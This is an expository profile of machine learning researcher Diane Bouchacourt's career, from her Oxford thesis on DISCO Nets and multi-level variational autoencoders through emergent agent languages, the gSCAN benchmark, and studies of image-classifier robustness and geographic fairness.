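# Diane Bouchacourt: a research career from Oxford to Meta FAIR

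## Doctoral research in Paris, Oxford and Cambridge, up to 2017

Diane Bouchacourt is a machine learning researcher who received a doctorate from the University of Oxford in 2017 and then joined Facebook AI Research, now Meta FAIR. Bouchacourt's early work was on probabilistic models, which estimate how likely different answers are, and on how these models represent images internally. Later papers were about the languages that artificial agents invent, then the robustness and fairness of image classifiers, and most recently the reliability of language models.

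Bouchacourt spent the first year of the doctorate at the Center for Visual Computing of Ecole Centrale Paris, then moved to Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford (Bouchacourt (2017), *Task-Oriented Learning of Structured Probability Distributions*). Oxford's record of the thesis lists the degree under the Department of Engineering Science. M. Pawan Kumar of Oxford and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research Cambridge supervised the work, and a Microsoft Research scholarship funded it. A three-month internship at Microsoft Research Cambridge, with Nowozin and Ryota Tomioka, led to the last of the thesis's three main chapters. Bouchacourt was the main author of the papers behind all three chapters, and reports having derived the mathematics, written the code and analysed the results.

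### Basic ideas

A machine learning model uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model does well on a set of examples. A loss function compares the model's answer with the correct one and returns a number that grows with the error. For a label, the loss may be 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong; for the position of a fingertip, it may be a distance in millimetres. The goal is generalization, the ability to do well on data that the model did not train on, so researchers hold some examples back and compute the loss on those.

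Many questions have more than one reasonable answer, such as where the hidden fingertips are in an image of a closed fist. A model that outputs a probability distribution gives the likelihood of each possible answer, so it can represent uncertainty that a single best guess leaves out. Sometimes the uncertainty is about a fact that nobody recorded, such as where the rider is in a photograph labelled only "riding a horse". That location is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the model has to infer.

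A model turns each input into an internal list of numbers, called a representation. Often each number mixes several properties of the input. Disentanglement means arranging the list so that separate parts encode separate properties, such as shape and colour, which lets a user change one without changing the other. Bouchacourt returned to this goal in the 2020s, in work on image recognition.

### Training for the loss that counts

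In her thesis, Bouchacourt argues that a model should be trained on the same loss that its users will later use to judge it. Common probabilistic methods instead fitted the data in the same way regardless of the model's purpose. This mismatch would do little harm if a model could reproduce the true distribution exactly, but real models usually cannot, and the training loss determines where they make errors.

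Bouchacourt illustrates the point with data that form two clusters in a plane and a model that can represent only one bell-shaped cloud. Loss A multiplies squared errors along the first axis by 10 and those along the second by 0.1; loss B does the reverse. On each loss, the model trained on that loss did better than the model trained on the other, with a test loss of 11.6 against 12.1 on A and 11.0 against 13.7 on B. This is a toy example, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2011, but it explains the aim of the rest of the thesis.

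In a 2015 paper with Kumar and Nowozin, Bouchacourt applied the idea to problems where the loss is known but part of the annotation is missing. Existing methods each had their own training algorithm, so nobody could tell whether a better result came from a better prediction rule or a better algorithm. Bouchacourt built a framework that includes these methods as special cases and trains them all in the same way. If three possible locations of the rider in the horse photograph have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 jointly with the label, one existing rule counts only the most probable location, 0.5, while another adds up all three, 0.8. Rules based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty, also favour labels whose probability is concentrated on few locations. On photographs with 20 candidate locations, the choice of rule made little difference. On recordings of gestures, where any of about 1,200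 frames might show the movement, the entropy rules made significantly fewer errors.

### DISCO Nets

The 2015 framework still returned a single answer, but in *DISCO Nets* (short for "dissimilarity coefficient networks"), Bouchacourt, Kumar and Nowozin (2016) proposed a neural network that returns many. They tested it on finding the three-dimensional positions of a hand's joints from a depth image, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera.

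The network receives the image and a list of random numbers, the noise. In the experiments, the noise consisted of 200 numbers between −1 and 1, fed in after the layers that process the image. The same image and noise always produce the same pose, but new noise produces another candidate, which is another sample from the model's distribution, Q. A user who needs only one pose takes the candidate with the smallest total loss relative to the others.

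Training has to bring Q close to the true distribution, P. Let DIV(P, Q) stand for the average loss between an output drawn from P and an output drawn from Q. Minimizing this term alone pulls the samples towards the truth, but it also favours a network that gives the same safe answer every time. The dissimilarity coefficient, which Rao introduced in 1982, corrects for this by subtracting the spread within each distribution:

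DISC(P, Q) = DIV(P, Q) − γ · DIV(Q, Q) − (1 − γ) · DIV(P, P)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much diversity among the samples counts. DIV(P, P) depends only on the data, so it can be left out of training. The remaining terms for one training image are the average loss between the correct pose and the samples, minus γ times the average loss between pairs of different samples. The loss can be any non-negative, symmetric function, so someone who cares mostly about the thumb and index finger can give those joints more weight.

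Statisticians already knew one version of this objective. If γ is 1/2 and the loss is ordinary distance, the objective is the negative of the energy score, a rule for grading probabilistic forecasts. The energy score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true distribution. So in principle, the objective reaches its minimum only when Q equals P.

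A two-sample example shows what the factor γ = ½ does. Suppose a hidden fingertip is at 0 mm half the time and at 10 mm the other half. One network always answers 5 mm. Its samples are 5 mm from the truth and 0 mm from each other, so its objective is 5 − ½ × 0 = 5. A second network matches the true distribution by drawing 0 or 10 with equal chance. When its two samples differ, their average distance from the truth is 5 and the distance between them is 10, so the objective is 5 − ½ × 10 = 0. When they coincide, the objective is 0 if they are right and 10 if they are wrong. The average over all cases is 2.5, which is better than the first network's 5 because lower is better. If γ were 0, the two networks would tie at 5. If γ were 1, a third network that drew −10 or 20 with equal chance would score the same as the second.

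Bouchacourt and colleagues tested their networks on the NYU Hand Pose dataset, which has 72,757 training frames of one person and 8,252 test frames of two people, and predicted the positions of 14 hand joints. They compared their networks with an ordinary network without noise, adding random jitter to its single answer to obtain candidates. They also tried a conditional GAN, in which a generator trains against a second network trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. Lower is better in the first two columns of results.

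| Model | Energy-score loss (mm) | Mean joint error (mm) | Frames with every joint within 80 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, largest jitter | 96.3 | 25.7 | 85.7% |
| DISCO Net, γ = 0 | 92.9 | 21.6 | 93.0% |
| DISCO Net, γ = 0.25 | 89.9 | 21.2 | 93.3% |
| DISCO Net, γ = 0.5 | 83.8 | 20.9 | 94.4% |
| Conditional GAN with layers from a DISCO Net | 128.9 | 31.8 | 78.5% |

Adding noise accounted for most of the fall in joint error, and the diversity term reduced it by only another 0.7 mm. NIPS (2016), the conference that accepted *DISCO Nets*, published the anonymous reviews alongside the paper. Two of the six reviewers asked whether the noise mainly acted as regularization, keeping the network from fitting its training examples too closely. The results for ordinary accuracy do not rule this out, and *DISCO Nets* reports that setting the noise to zero at test time gave similar accuracy.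 The diversity term made a larger difference to the energy-score loss, but that measure favours the network with γ at 0.5, which was trained on it.

The comparisons with other systems were mixed. After training on all the available frames, the best DISCO Net had a mean error of 20.7 mm, level with one specialized hand-pose system of the time but well behind the best such system, which had an error of 16.0 mm. The conditional GAN failed completely when trained from scratch, and the authors acknowledged that a better design might exist. One reviewer called it an odd choice of baseline, given how hard such models were to train, and suggested a variational method instead.

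Reviewers also objected that the paper used a single dataset. One doubted that the training signal was strong enough for data as complex as natural images, and thought it optimistic to expect a match beyond averages and simple correlations. Bouchacourt's next experiment, which gives that doubt some support, extended the method to discrete outputs, where picking the highest-scoring answer involves a jump and ordinary gradient-based training fails. The abstract of her 2017 talk *DISCO Nets*, given at a Microsoft event in Cambridge, describes the extension as a success.

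Bouchacourt is more cautious in the thesis, where the task was to predict how 12 people would rate a face on 20 traits, such as kindness. The new method reproduced how ratings of different traits vary together, which a standard network did not. Its overall divergence from the real ratings was 0.0093, against 0.0106 for the standard network, but this was not a significant improvement on 600 test faces. Bouchacourt attributed this to the score itself, which is related to the energy score and was more sensitive to errors in the averages than to errors in how the traits vary together.

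### The Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder

In the work from the Cambridge internship, the user doesn't specify a loss and only sorts the data into groups, for instance photographs by person. Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin (2017) set out to learn a disentangled representation from these groups in *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder*.

They started from the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns an image into a distribution over a short list of latent numbers, called the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. The standard version handles every image independently, so it cannot use the groups. The new model splits the code into "content", which all images in a group share, and "style", which is specific to each image.

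For each image the encoder produces one bell-shaped (Normal) distribution for style and one for content. The model then multiplies the content distributions of the whole group together. The product is again Normal, and for a single number in the code its variance and mean are:

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²  and  μ = σ² · Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

More precise estimates therefore get more weight, and each added image reduces the uncertainty. If a blurred photograph gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1, and a sharp one gives 4 with variance 1/3, the group's value is 3.5 with variance 1/4.

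The decoder must then rebuild each image from the shared content and that image's own style. Training maximizes the following quantity for each group:

(reconstruction quality, summed over images) − (style penalty, summed over images) − (content penalty, once)

Each penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a code's distribution is from a fixed reference distribution. A property that varies within the group cannot go into the content, because every image in the group has the same content. A property shared by the images could go into either part, but putting it in the content adds less to the total penalty, because the content's penalty counts only once per group. The model needs no information about what the groups mean.

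When Bouchacourt and colleagues pooled the face images by averaging their content distributions instead of multiplying them, information about identity seemed to leak into the style. They also tried an ordinary variational autoencoder with an extra penalty for differences in content within a group. With a large code, that model left the content empty and stored everything in the style.

The tests used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, grouped by digit, and 811,792 photographs of 98,880 celebrities, grouped by person. The 25,000 people in the face test set did not appear in training, so the test measured generalization to new identities. When the authors swapped styles between two photographs, the facial features stayed with the content, while the background and head direction followed the style. Pooling images of the same digit also helped. The model misread one handwritten digit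 as a 0 when given that image alone, but corrected the mistake when given other images of the same digit.

The authors then trained a classifier to identify the digit or the person from the codes. Content codes were as informative as the full code of an ordinary variational autoencoder, while style codes contained little information about either. This is better evidence than the swapped pictures, which readers can only judge by eye. The authors note that the field had no standard measure of disentanglement.

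They also noted that large groups do not fit in memory, and that training on part of a group biases the objective in a way they had not yet analysed. They had tested only images and wanted to try text next. The method also depends on what the groups share, because nothing in the objective singles out identity. If all the pictures of each actor came from one film set, the content could include the set as well as the face. When Bouchacourt submitted the thesis in September 2017, the paper was under review at the AAAI conference and a UK patent application covered the work.

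## Joining Facebook AI Research and studying the languages of artificial agents, 2018 to 2020

Facebook AI Research (FAIR) was Facebook's laboratory for fundamental AI research. Bouchacourt submitted her Oxford thesis in September 2017, and a paper from August 2018 gives FAIR as her affiliation, so she probably joined between those dates. A 2019 paper lists her at the Paris office.

The August 2018 paper is also Bouchacourt's first with Marco Baroni listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Baroni has a doctorate in linguistics and joined FAIR in 2016. According to ICREA's page *Baroni, Marco*, he became a research professor at ICREA, a Catalan research institute, in 2019 and works at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona.

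Bouchacourt and Baroni worked on emergent communication, the study of signalling systems that artificial agents invent when they must cooperate on a task. The agents start with meaningless symbols, and training rewards them only for success at the task. Researchers hope to learn how human language might have arisen, and eventually to build agents that can talk with people.

### Do the symbols stand for concepts?

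In 2017, Angeliki Lazaridou, Alexander Peysakhovich and Baroni published a referential game that uses real photographs. One round goes as follows:

1. The sender receives photographs of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The target is always on the left.
2. The sender chooses one symbol from a fixed list, for example of 100 symbols.
3. The receiver gets the symbol and both photographs in random order, and picks one photograph.
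4. If the receiver picks the target, both agents get a reward of 1.

In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, for instance another beaver. This should lead the agents to use a symbol for "beaver", since they can't rely on details of an image that only one of them sees.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both versions and examined the agents' internal representations. An existing image-recognition network first turned each photograph into 4,096 numbers that reflect what it shows, and each agent then turned these into its own representation. For every pair of test images, Bouchacourt and Baroni computed how similar the two images were in the sender's representation, in the receiver's and in the original input. They then correlated these similarities. A correlation of 1 means that two representations rank the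 image pairs by similarity in the same order.

The researchers expected the agents' representations to stay close to the input, but when both agents saw the same photographs, successful pairs agreed with each other at 0.98 and with the input at only 0.33. The similarity between two photographs of avocados was 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. When the agents saw different photographs, they agreed with each other at 0.90 and with the input at about 0.4.

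The agents then played the game with random noise, which depicts nothing, in place of the photographs. Agents from the same-photograph game still found the target 95% of the time, and those from the different-photograph game 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Swapping the target within a noise pair changed the sender's preferred symbol in more than 99% of cases. The symbol therefore seems to have expressed a comparison, such as "the brighter one", rather than the name of a thing. Any consistent difference is enough to tell two images apart, so success at the game does not show that the symbols carry concepts.

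However, the agents succeeded 83% of the time in the different-photograph game, so their symbols must have tracked something that photographs of the same kind of thing share. The noise test therefore does not prove that the agents ignored concepts entirely. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) calls the main result unsurprising, because agents can win by compressing low-level image details into a code. That study looked for conditions that favour meaningful symbols, using a game where the receiver chooses among 128 images.

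### Conversations about fruit and tools

In *How agents see things*, communication was the whole task and each agent had a fixed role. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019) introduced a game closer to human conversation. One agent receives a fruit and the other receives two tools, all described by properties such as "has a pit" or "has a blade". The agents take turns sending one of ten symbols until one of them chooses a tool. They win if the chosen tool suits the fruit at least as well as the other one. For a peach, an axe is worse than a spoon but better than a hammer. The game assigns roles at random, so each agent must learn both.

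Without communication or memory of earlier turns, the agents chose correctly 84.8% of the time, because some tools suit most fruits. Memory alone raised this to 88.5%, communication alone to 96.9%, and the two together to 97.4%. With both, the agents reached 95.3% on kinds of fruit not seen in training.

To test whether the messages affected behavior, the authors compared how an agent acted after the real message with how it would have acted after other messages. When both agents had memory, each influenced the other at least once in 78% of games. Useful conversations developed in this game even though neither agent had lost its memory, whereas earlier studies had suggested that at least one might have to. A separate classifier identified the fruit from the messages 37% of the time, compared with about 6% for guesses based on how often each fruit appeared.

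However, each agent had its own code. When an agent played with a copy of itself, accuracy fell to 67%, well below that of agents that could not communicate. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that giving agents symmetrical roles is not enough to produce a shared language, and proposed trying larger groups.

### Sending only what is needed

*Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), on which Bouchacourt was the third of four authors, measured how much information agents put into their messages. In one of the games, the sender sees a number from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits, or eight yes-or-no answers, to specify. The receiver already has some of the bits and must produce the whole number. If it has five, the sender needs to supply only three, but it can send all eight.

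In successful runs, the average information carried by the messages, or their entropy, stayed close to the minimum. The same happened when agents sorted pairs of handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The effect was stronger when training used signals closer to discrete symbols. Such signals also helped the agents avoid learning wrong labels. When half of the training labels were shuffled, networks without a discrete channel began to memorize the errors, while agents with a sufficiently discrete one kept their high accuracy on new images.

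This may explain the noise result in *How agents see things*. Naming one of about 500 categories takes roughly 9 bits, whereas comparing the brightness of two images takes far fewer.

The finding covers only runs in which the agents learned the game, about one in five with one training method. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.57 between entropy and task success across many languages, but it does not find that entropy is strictly minimized and leaves the question open.

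The same four researchers also released EGG, a toolkit for building such games, in 2019.

### Generalization without compositionality

Human language is compositional, so someone who knows "blue" and "circle" can understand "blue circle" without having heard the phrase before. Many researchers assumed that agents' languages would also need this property to describe new combinations. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), with Bouchacourt again as third author, tested this assumption in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*.

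Their sender describes an object with two to four attributes, such as colour and shape, each with 4 to 100 possible values. It sends a short sequence of symbols, from which the receiver must reconstruct every attribute. The authors held back 10% of the combinations for testing. One of their measures of compositionality, which builds on earlier measures of disentanglement, asks whether each position in the message is about a single attribute:

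score = average over positions of (I₁ − I₂) / H

H is the entropy of the symbols in a position, I₁ is the most information they give about any one attribute, and I₂ is the second most. If a position has an entropy of 2 bits and gives 1.5 bits of information about colour and 0.5 about shape, it scores (1.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. A position whose symbols depend only on colour scores 1.

Agents generalized almost perfectly once there were enough possible objects, with a correlation of 0.86 between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new combinations. The effect remained when the number of training examples was held fixed, so seeing more examples does not fully explain it. Compositionality correlated significantly with generalization in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, languages with over 98% accuracy had compositionality scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

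Compositionality still had advantages. Among languages that scored above 0.5 on the position measure, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. New receivers trained to understand fixed senders also learned faster when the language was more compositional. The correlation between the score and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design, but only 0.35 for a quite different kind of network.

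The lack of a correlation with generalization is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even the most compositional languages in the setting the paper examined closely were far from the maximum score of 1. But other experiments support the same conclusion. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), a reply to this line of work, itself cites experiments in which researchers controlled the language directly and non-compositional languages sometimes generalized better than compositional ones.

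### The gSCAN benchmark

Compositional generalization, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, is also a problem for models that follow human instructions. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN, a test that pairs commands such as "jump twice" with sequences of actions. SCAN has no surroundings, so it cannot test words like "small", whose meaning depends on what else is there. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) added a grid of objects to create gSCAN, or "grounded SCAN". Laura Ruis led the work during an internship at FAIR, and Bouchacourt was one of her four co-authors.

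In one example, the command is "walk to the small red circle cautiously". The agent faces east on a six-by-six grid, with a red circle two cells ahead and a larger red circle elsewhere. The model has to pick the smaller circle and apply "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step. A single wrong action counts as failure, so the model must output exactly this sequence: turn left, turn right, turn right, turn left, walk, and then the same five actions again.

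The researchers trained a standard neural network on more than 300,000 examples but held back certain combinations. The network was right on 98% of ordinary test commands. It also did well at pushing a heavy square that it had only seen pulled, but it did poorly on most other new combinations. It had learned to walk south and to walk west, yet it never reached a target to the south-west. Typically it went all the way in one direction and failed to turn. It scored 23% when it had to combine "pull" with "while spinning", both of which it had seen in training. On commands containing "cautiously", it scored 0% after one example of the word and under 5% after 50.

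In *Think before you act*, Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt (2020) proposed a simple improvement in which the model first predicts which cell holds the target, then uses that prediction to focus on the right part of the grid while it generates actions. Accuracy rose on two kinds of new object description, from 55% to 87% for yellow squares that training commands had never called "yellow", and from 24% to about 80% for red squares that had never been the target.

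The model still failed to treat "small" as a relative term. It scored about 50% on this test, no better than an existing version that also predicted the target. It scored only 28–42% when the command did not mention a colour to narrow the choice. It made no progress on tests that required a new way of moving.

### Later results

Qiu, Hu and colleagues soon got better results with a more general model in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* (2021). They used a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and let information flow in both directions between the command and the grid. The model largely solved the tests of object descriptions, including "small", but its accuracy on most tests fell sharply when it was trained on less than about 40% of the data. On the two adverb tests, it usually reached the right object but moved in the wrong manner.

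In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) had a model generate related commands and solutions for the current grid, then use them as examples. This raised accuracy on pulling while spinning to 80%. The table gives the percentage of commands each model carried out exactly. A dash means Heinze-Deml and Bouchacourt reported no improvement.

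| New combination | Original baseline | Target predicted first | Transformer | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" applied to a square | 55 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Red square as target | 24 | 80 | 99 | 98 |
| "Small" for a medium-sized circle | 35 | 53 | 99 | 99 |
| Pushing a heavy square | 93 | – | 100 | 99 |
| Pulling while spinning | 23 | – | 22 | 80 |
| Target to the south-west | 0 | – | 0 | 3 |
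| "Cautiously" after one example | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The last two tests remain hard because they require sequences of actions whose pattern is rare in the training data. Spilsbury and colleagues did not use a pre-trained model, so their scores are little evidence of how current large language models would perform.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that better prompts raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on new combinations in the older SCAN test from 16.7% to 99.7%. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes a specialized system that scored 99.6% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars. Transformers trained directly on SCAN still failed on longer sequences and new sentence patterns.

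More varied training data also helps, as it did in the reconstruction game that Chaabouni and colleagues used. But according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), other studies have found that training on many combinations is not always enough.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab still described language models as unreliable at compositional generalization, even though the models can solve some tasks beyond human ability. The researchers had more success by training a model inside a harness, a program that stores a long input and lets the model split the task into smaller calls. After training only on short tasks, this system could handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model on its own improved less. The method depends on the model reliably solving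 the smaller pieces.

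## Robustness and fairness of image recognition, 2021 to 2024

In 2021, Bouchacourt turned from invented languages and written instructions to image recognition. She studied a question similar to the one behind gSCAN, whether a model still works when familiar things appear in an unfamiliar way. People recognize a chair when it is on its side, far away or lit by a red lamp. A robust model can do the same, keeping its accuracy when inputs change in ways that should not matter.

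Bouchacourt worked on robustness and fairness mainly with two colleagues at FAIR. Mark Ibrahim joined the laboratory in July 2019 and was a staff research engineer there in 2024, according to *Mark Ibrahim Resume*. Ari Morcos has a doctorate in neurobiology from Harvard and worked at DeepMind from 2016 to 2018 before moving to FAIR. Morcos is now co-founder and chief executive of DatologyAI, which selects and improves training data for AI models, according to AI Engineer's *Ari Morcos*.

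### Where robustness comes from

A model is invariant to a change in an image, such as a shift to the left, if its representation of the image stays the same after the change. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) compared three possible sources of invariance: the design of the network, the training images, and data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a convolutional network and a vision transformer. The convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so it should cope well with shifted objects. The vision transformer has no such filters built in.

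They measured invariance as follows:

invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the distance between the model's representations of an image and its altered copy, and b is the distance between its representations of two randomly chosen images, one of which has been altered. A score of 1 means the alteration did not change the representation, and a score of 0 means the altered copy's representation is as far from the original's as an unrelated image's would be.

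Training made both the convolutional network and the vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes in colour and brightness, but less invariant to rotation. The gains appeared even without data augmentation, which added only a little more. The design of the network mattered less than expected. Even before training, the vision transformer was more invariant to shifts than the convolutional network. Bouchacourt and her co-authors concluded that invariance comes mainly from the data.

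Augmentation still improved accuracy. The convolutional network classified 63.5% of test images correctly without it and 70.1% with the standard method, which cuts out a random part of each image and enlarges it. Random shifts alone gave 69.1%, although this kind of network should need them least. But the standard method lowered accuracy on about 12% of categories, by as much as 22 percentage points.

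One reason may be that images in different categories vary in different ways. The researchers altered one image and checked whether it became more similar to another image of the same category. The best alteration for each category raised similarity by 3.4% on average, while the best single alteration for all categories had almost no effect. Rotation was often the best alteration for fabrics such as velvet and wool, since cloth has no right way up. But choosing augmentations separately for each category did not noticeably improve accuracy.

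### Pose, size and background

For *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022), Ibrahim, Garrido, Morcos, Bouchacourt and colleagues generated more than 7 million images from three-dimensional computer models, because simple edits to a photograph cannot show an object, such as a chair, from behind. They used 54 kinds of object, with 50 examples of each, and placed them on photographic backgrounds.

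The researchers trained eleven existing models to recognize the objects in a standard setting, for example upright and at a fixed size. They did this in two ways, adjusting either only a final layer or the whole network. They then tested the models on new objects of the same kinds, changing one property at a time. The table gives average accuracy in the standard setting and the percentage points lost after each change.

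| | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the standard setting | 72.3% | 82.7% |
| Loss from a new pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Loss from a new background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Loss from a new size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Loss from a new position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Loss from a new lighting colour | 2.1 | 3.2 |

A new pose cut the accuracy of the fully trained models from about 83% to 33%. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, lost 51 percentage points. The authors suggest that models handle changes in position and colour better because ordinary data augmentation can imitate them.

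They also concluded that training the whole network makes models less robust, but this depends on the measure. Models trained this way lost only slightly more accuracy on average (20.4 points against 19.8) and were still more accurate after every change.

Varied training images helped, but a considerable gap remained for pose and size even when half of the images varied. The models were also poor at applying what they had learned about one kind of object to another. When only half of the kinds varied in training, the average gap rose to 50 points, more than double the gap with no variation. The models may have learned to treat an unusual pose as a sign that an object belonged to one of the kinds that varied.

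Badr Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and others studied real photographs for *ImageNet-X* (2022). They had people label 50,000 ImageNet images with sixteen properties, such as pose and occlusion, and found similar weaknesses in more than 2,200 models, according to Ibrahim's website, *math + software*. In 2021, Bouchacourt returned to disentanglement, the aim of the Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder, with Ibrahim and Stéphane Deny. They showed that giving a change such as rotation its own part of the representation forces abrupt jumps in the encoder.

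### Household objects around the world

Objects also look different in different homes, so a model that is not robust may work worse for some people than for others. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday objects that records each household's country and income. They traced differences in accuracy to the objects and their surroundings. For example, dish soap varies by country, and households without a bathroom keep their toothbrushes elsewhere.

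In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), including Bouchacourt and Ibrahim, examined which visual differences were associated with recognition errors. They divided households into three income groups and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. CLIP's accuracy fell by 25.7% from the high-income to the low-income group, and most other models had similar drops.

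Annotators compared about 14,000 photographs with typical images of the same object and marked what was different. They marked texture in 10.2% of low-income photographs but only 2.0% of high-income ones. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each property:

error ratio = (share among mistakes − share among all images) / share among all images

In the low-income group, CLIP's ratio for texture was 1.7, the highest of any property. A ratio of 1.7 would mean, for example, that 10% of all images have an unusual texture but 27% of the misclassified ones do. Occlusion and dark lighting also had high ratios in this group.

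These findings are associations, but a small experiment supports the role of texture. Among photographs from low-income households that annotators had marked for texture, an ordinary network classified 25.2% correctly, while one trained to rely less on texture classified 29.3% correctly. Annotators marked only about a tenth of low-income photographs this way, so the improvement could close only a small part of the gap.

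Some apparent errors may also come from the labels, which the households supplied themselves. Annotators disputed 18% of the labels. When the researchers showed the disputed photographs to people in several countries, those from the photograph's region rejected the label 49% of the time and outsiders 47%. This suggests that regional differences in the meaning of words were not the main cause of the disputes. Disputed labels could still be more common in poorer homes. The data also include no low-income households in Europe, which makes the effects of income and region hard to separate.

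### Did better benchmark scores narrow the gaps?

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, again with Bouchacourt and Ibrahim, 2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and on GeoDE, a similar collection from six regions. For each percentage point that models gained on ImageNet, they gained an average of 1.44 points on standard generalization tests, such as recognizing sketches, but only 0.53 on Dollar Street.

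The accuracy gap between Europe, where the models did best, and Africa, where they did worst, did not narrow. ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, had an average gap of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE. The best CLIP model had gaps of 17.0 and 6.5. On Dollar Street, accuracy rose almost twice as fast for Europe as for Africa, and the gap was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Part of this difference is expected, because a model with low accuracy everywhere cannot have a large gap. On GeoDE, better benchmark scores did not predict a smaller gap.

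Larger models and more training data did not narrow the gap either, but more representative data did. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a vision transformer on Dollar Street photographs. The gap fell from 17.1 to 5.5 points on Dollar Street, and from 4.9 to 1.6 on GeoDE, which they had not used for training. Accuracy on Dollar Street also rose from 23% to 77%, so the model had probably learned how that dataset names its objects as well as how they look in different homes. The improvement on GeoDE is therefore more convincing.

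### Spurious correlations and worst-group accuracy

A model can also fail on some groups because of a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in some of the data but not elsewhere. The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that the model must sort into landbirds and waterbirds. About 95% of the training pictures show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. The rarer of the two mismatches makes up only 1%.

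If the background matches the object in 95% of pictures, a model that used only the background would be right on those pictures and wrong on all the mismatched ones. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, which would be 0% for this model.

GroupDRO, a method from 2019, concentrates training on the group with the highest loss and needs a group label for every training picture. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, found that it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 66.4% to 86.5%. Their method, XRM, finds groups without such labels. It trains two networks on different halves of the data and makes each copy the other's confident mistakes, so that both rely on the shortcut and misclassify the pictures that do not fit it. With the groups XRM found, GroupDRO reached 88.1%.

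### Testing the benchmarks

Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks like Waterbirds, but how well a method ranks can depend on the benchmark. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, examined published results for 22 methods. DFR, which retrains a network's last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a benchmark of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass or dim light. Scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. They varied by about the same amount on both, so the difference in rankings was not due to one benchmark having become too easy.

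The authors proposed three properties that a valid benchmark should have, and tested eight existing benchmarks for them:

- ERM Failure: a model with ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization or ERM, should do worse on some groups than on others. Otherwise there is nothing to fix. The test is the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative Power: different methods should get different scores. The test is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
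- Convergent Validity: a benchmark should agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

Convergent Validity requires a definition of "similar". Counting how often background and bird occur together is not enough. If every background were random noise, the records could still list it as "land" or "water", but no model could use it. The authors instead measured how much the spurious correlation hurts a particular model:

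K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

X stands for the test images in the worst group and Y for their correct labels. M_ERM is the model trained in the ordinary way. M_RW is the same model trained with more weight on rare groups, where each image's weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of its group. In Waterbirds, an image from the group with 1% of the images gets a weight of 100, and one from the largest group, with 73%, gets about 1.4.

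K is therefore high when discouraging the shortcut makes the correct answers much more likely, and near 0 when the shortcut hardly matters. If the ordinary model gives a picture's correct label a probability of 0.2 and the reweighted model gives it 0.8, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4.

The paper tested K by altering Waterbirds. K rose when the link between bird and background was strengthened or the bird was made harder to see, and fell when noise was added to the background. The paper also introduced two benchmarks. Citybirds is a version of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses pictures from Asia and Europe in which the region is too hard to detect to be a useful shortcut.

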